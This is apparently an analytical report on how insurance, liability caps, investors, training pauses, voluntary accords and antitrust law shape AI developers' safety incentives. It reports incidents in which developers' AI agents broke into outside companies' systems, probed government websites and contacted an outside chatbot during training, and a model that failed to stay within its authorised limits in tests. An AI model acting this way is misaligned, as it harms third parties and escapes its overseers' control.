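Anthropic gave investors the same warning in October 2026, when it published its plans to go public. It wrote that any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

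AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage. An insurer that had sold $300 million of cover would bear 0.3% of that loss, which gives it little reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A developer with a captive still pays for its own losses, so it still has an incentive to take care, but the arrangement doesn't bring in an outsider to check its work.

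Contracts move some of the losses to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer pays $1 million a year and a faulty agent costs it $20 million, OpenAI would owe at most $1 million, or 5% of the loss. Developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises of compensation. The limits don't bind injured third parties.

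### Whether customers and investors reacted

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had attacked outside companies. Reuters found no reported damage from these incidents. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling one. It asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to improve defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

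Only customers whom the incidents had not hurt could have imposed a commercial penalty, and there is no clear sign that they did. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, compared with the more than $40 billion reported in mid-August. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the jump is so large for six weeks. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

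Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its filing with the securities regulator. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half.

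But he also reports that growth slowed to 45% over three months. If that compares one quarter with the next, the equivalent figure for the quarter before was nearly 150%, as Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. His explanations for the slowdown are model quality, data retention and the season.

Revenue growth alone can't show that customers ignored the incidents, because nobody knows how fast revenue would otherwise have grown. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have grown by 60% in the third quarter, the company lost about $1.7 billion in sales even though its revenue rose by $5 billion. Customers who disliked what they read also had few alternatives, since several leading developers had made similar disclosures within weeks of one another.

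In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence and mentioned the recent security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, business professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Press estimates still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were offered.

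Heavy demand shows only that investors found the price attractive, and they might have paid more without the incidents. Economists can't do an event study of either company's July or August disclosures, because neither was publicly traded at the time.

Shareholders will also have limited power over Anthropic. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). This could protect managers who spend money on safety from impatient investors, but it would equally protect managers who spend too little on it.

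### Pauses and withheld models

Developers have sometimes restricted their models without waiting for customers or insurers to object. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to approved users because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The restriction cost Anthropic sales and made insurers' work harder, since they could not examine the model themselves. CSIS cites an analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

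Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Both pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked that decision to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites.

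OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The company acted before the model could harm customers, though the incidents involving earlier models had presumably made OpenAI more cautious.

Anthropic stopped some outside testing of its models' hacking abilities in August and paused its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations. The company also said in a filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports.

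These pauses were probably much cheaper than grounding an airliner. Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX while it was grounded, but a developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic was taking in about $1.3 billion a week at its third-quarter rate. The main drawback of a pause is the risk that a competitor gets ahead, and that risk was smaller than usual in August because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back.

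Six months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news outlet Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No accident prompted the change, which followed the reasoning of the race models that a firm gains little by stopping alone. Anthropic's pauses that summer show that it could still choose to stop, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

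Anthropic also warns investors in its IPO filing that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and that it can't guarantee the rest of the industry will adopt similar safeguards, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). Although companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, these warnings match what Anthropic did in February.

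### Asking for common rules

A developer that fears being overtaken has reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as confirming that it will not slow down alone.

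OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay, as did Elon Musk, and Altman promised to accept evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

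The airlines of the 1920s also asked for common rules, but they were trying to win over a public that was afraid to fly. AI developers' customers were spending more every month. The developers say they fear a competitor that moves faster, so they need a rule that binds the competitor. The Air Commerce Act bound competitors by making licences compulsory. The White House accord doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign, or penalise one that signs and then breaks its commitments.

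The investor David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could make the accord harder to ignore. Companies buy policies that protect their directors and executives from personal liability. Sacks argued that if a company had reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to pay. Executives would then be risking their own money, which Boeing's managers largely were not. But because the threat depends on written reports, employees would also have a reason not to write them, much as car makers may have learned from the Pinto case not to put safety calculations on paper.

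Competition law can make it risky for developers to agree on rules among themselves. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that American courts might treat an agreement to pause development as a restriction of output, like a group of manufacturers agreeing to produce less. Fear of an antitrust suit may discourage developers even from cooperation that a court would allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that had already been released, and Felstead suggests that this fear may be why.

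He proposes that Congress protect agreements that limit output for a demonstrable safety reason, for a fixed time and subject to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of safety information from antitrust law, as it did for computer security in 2015. Airlines pool their accident data in a system that includes the regulator, so they can more easily show that they are not using it to fix prices.

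Critics of common rules say the leading companies would gain from them. A hypothetical audit requirement costing $10 million a year would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. Agreements to slow down could also protect the leaders from competitors who would otherwise catch up. Felstead accepts that competition authorities should stay suspicious, and notes that the industry already shows signs of concentration.

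This objection is strongest against rules that the leading companies write themselves, or that apply equally to every developer. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, because few start-ups can afford to build them. CSIS suggests that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against published standards. Developers would then have less control over the standards, though they might still choose the most lenient checker.
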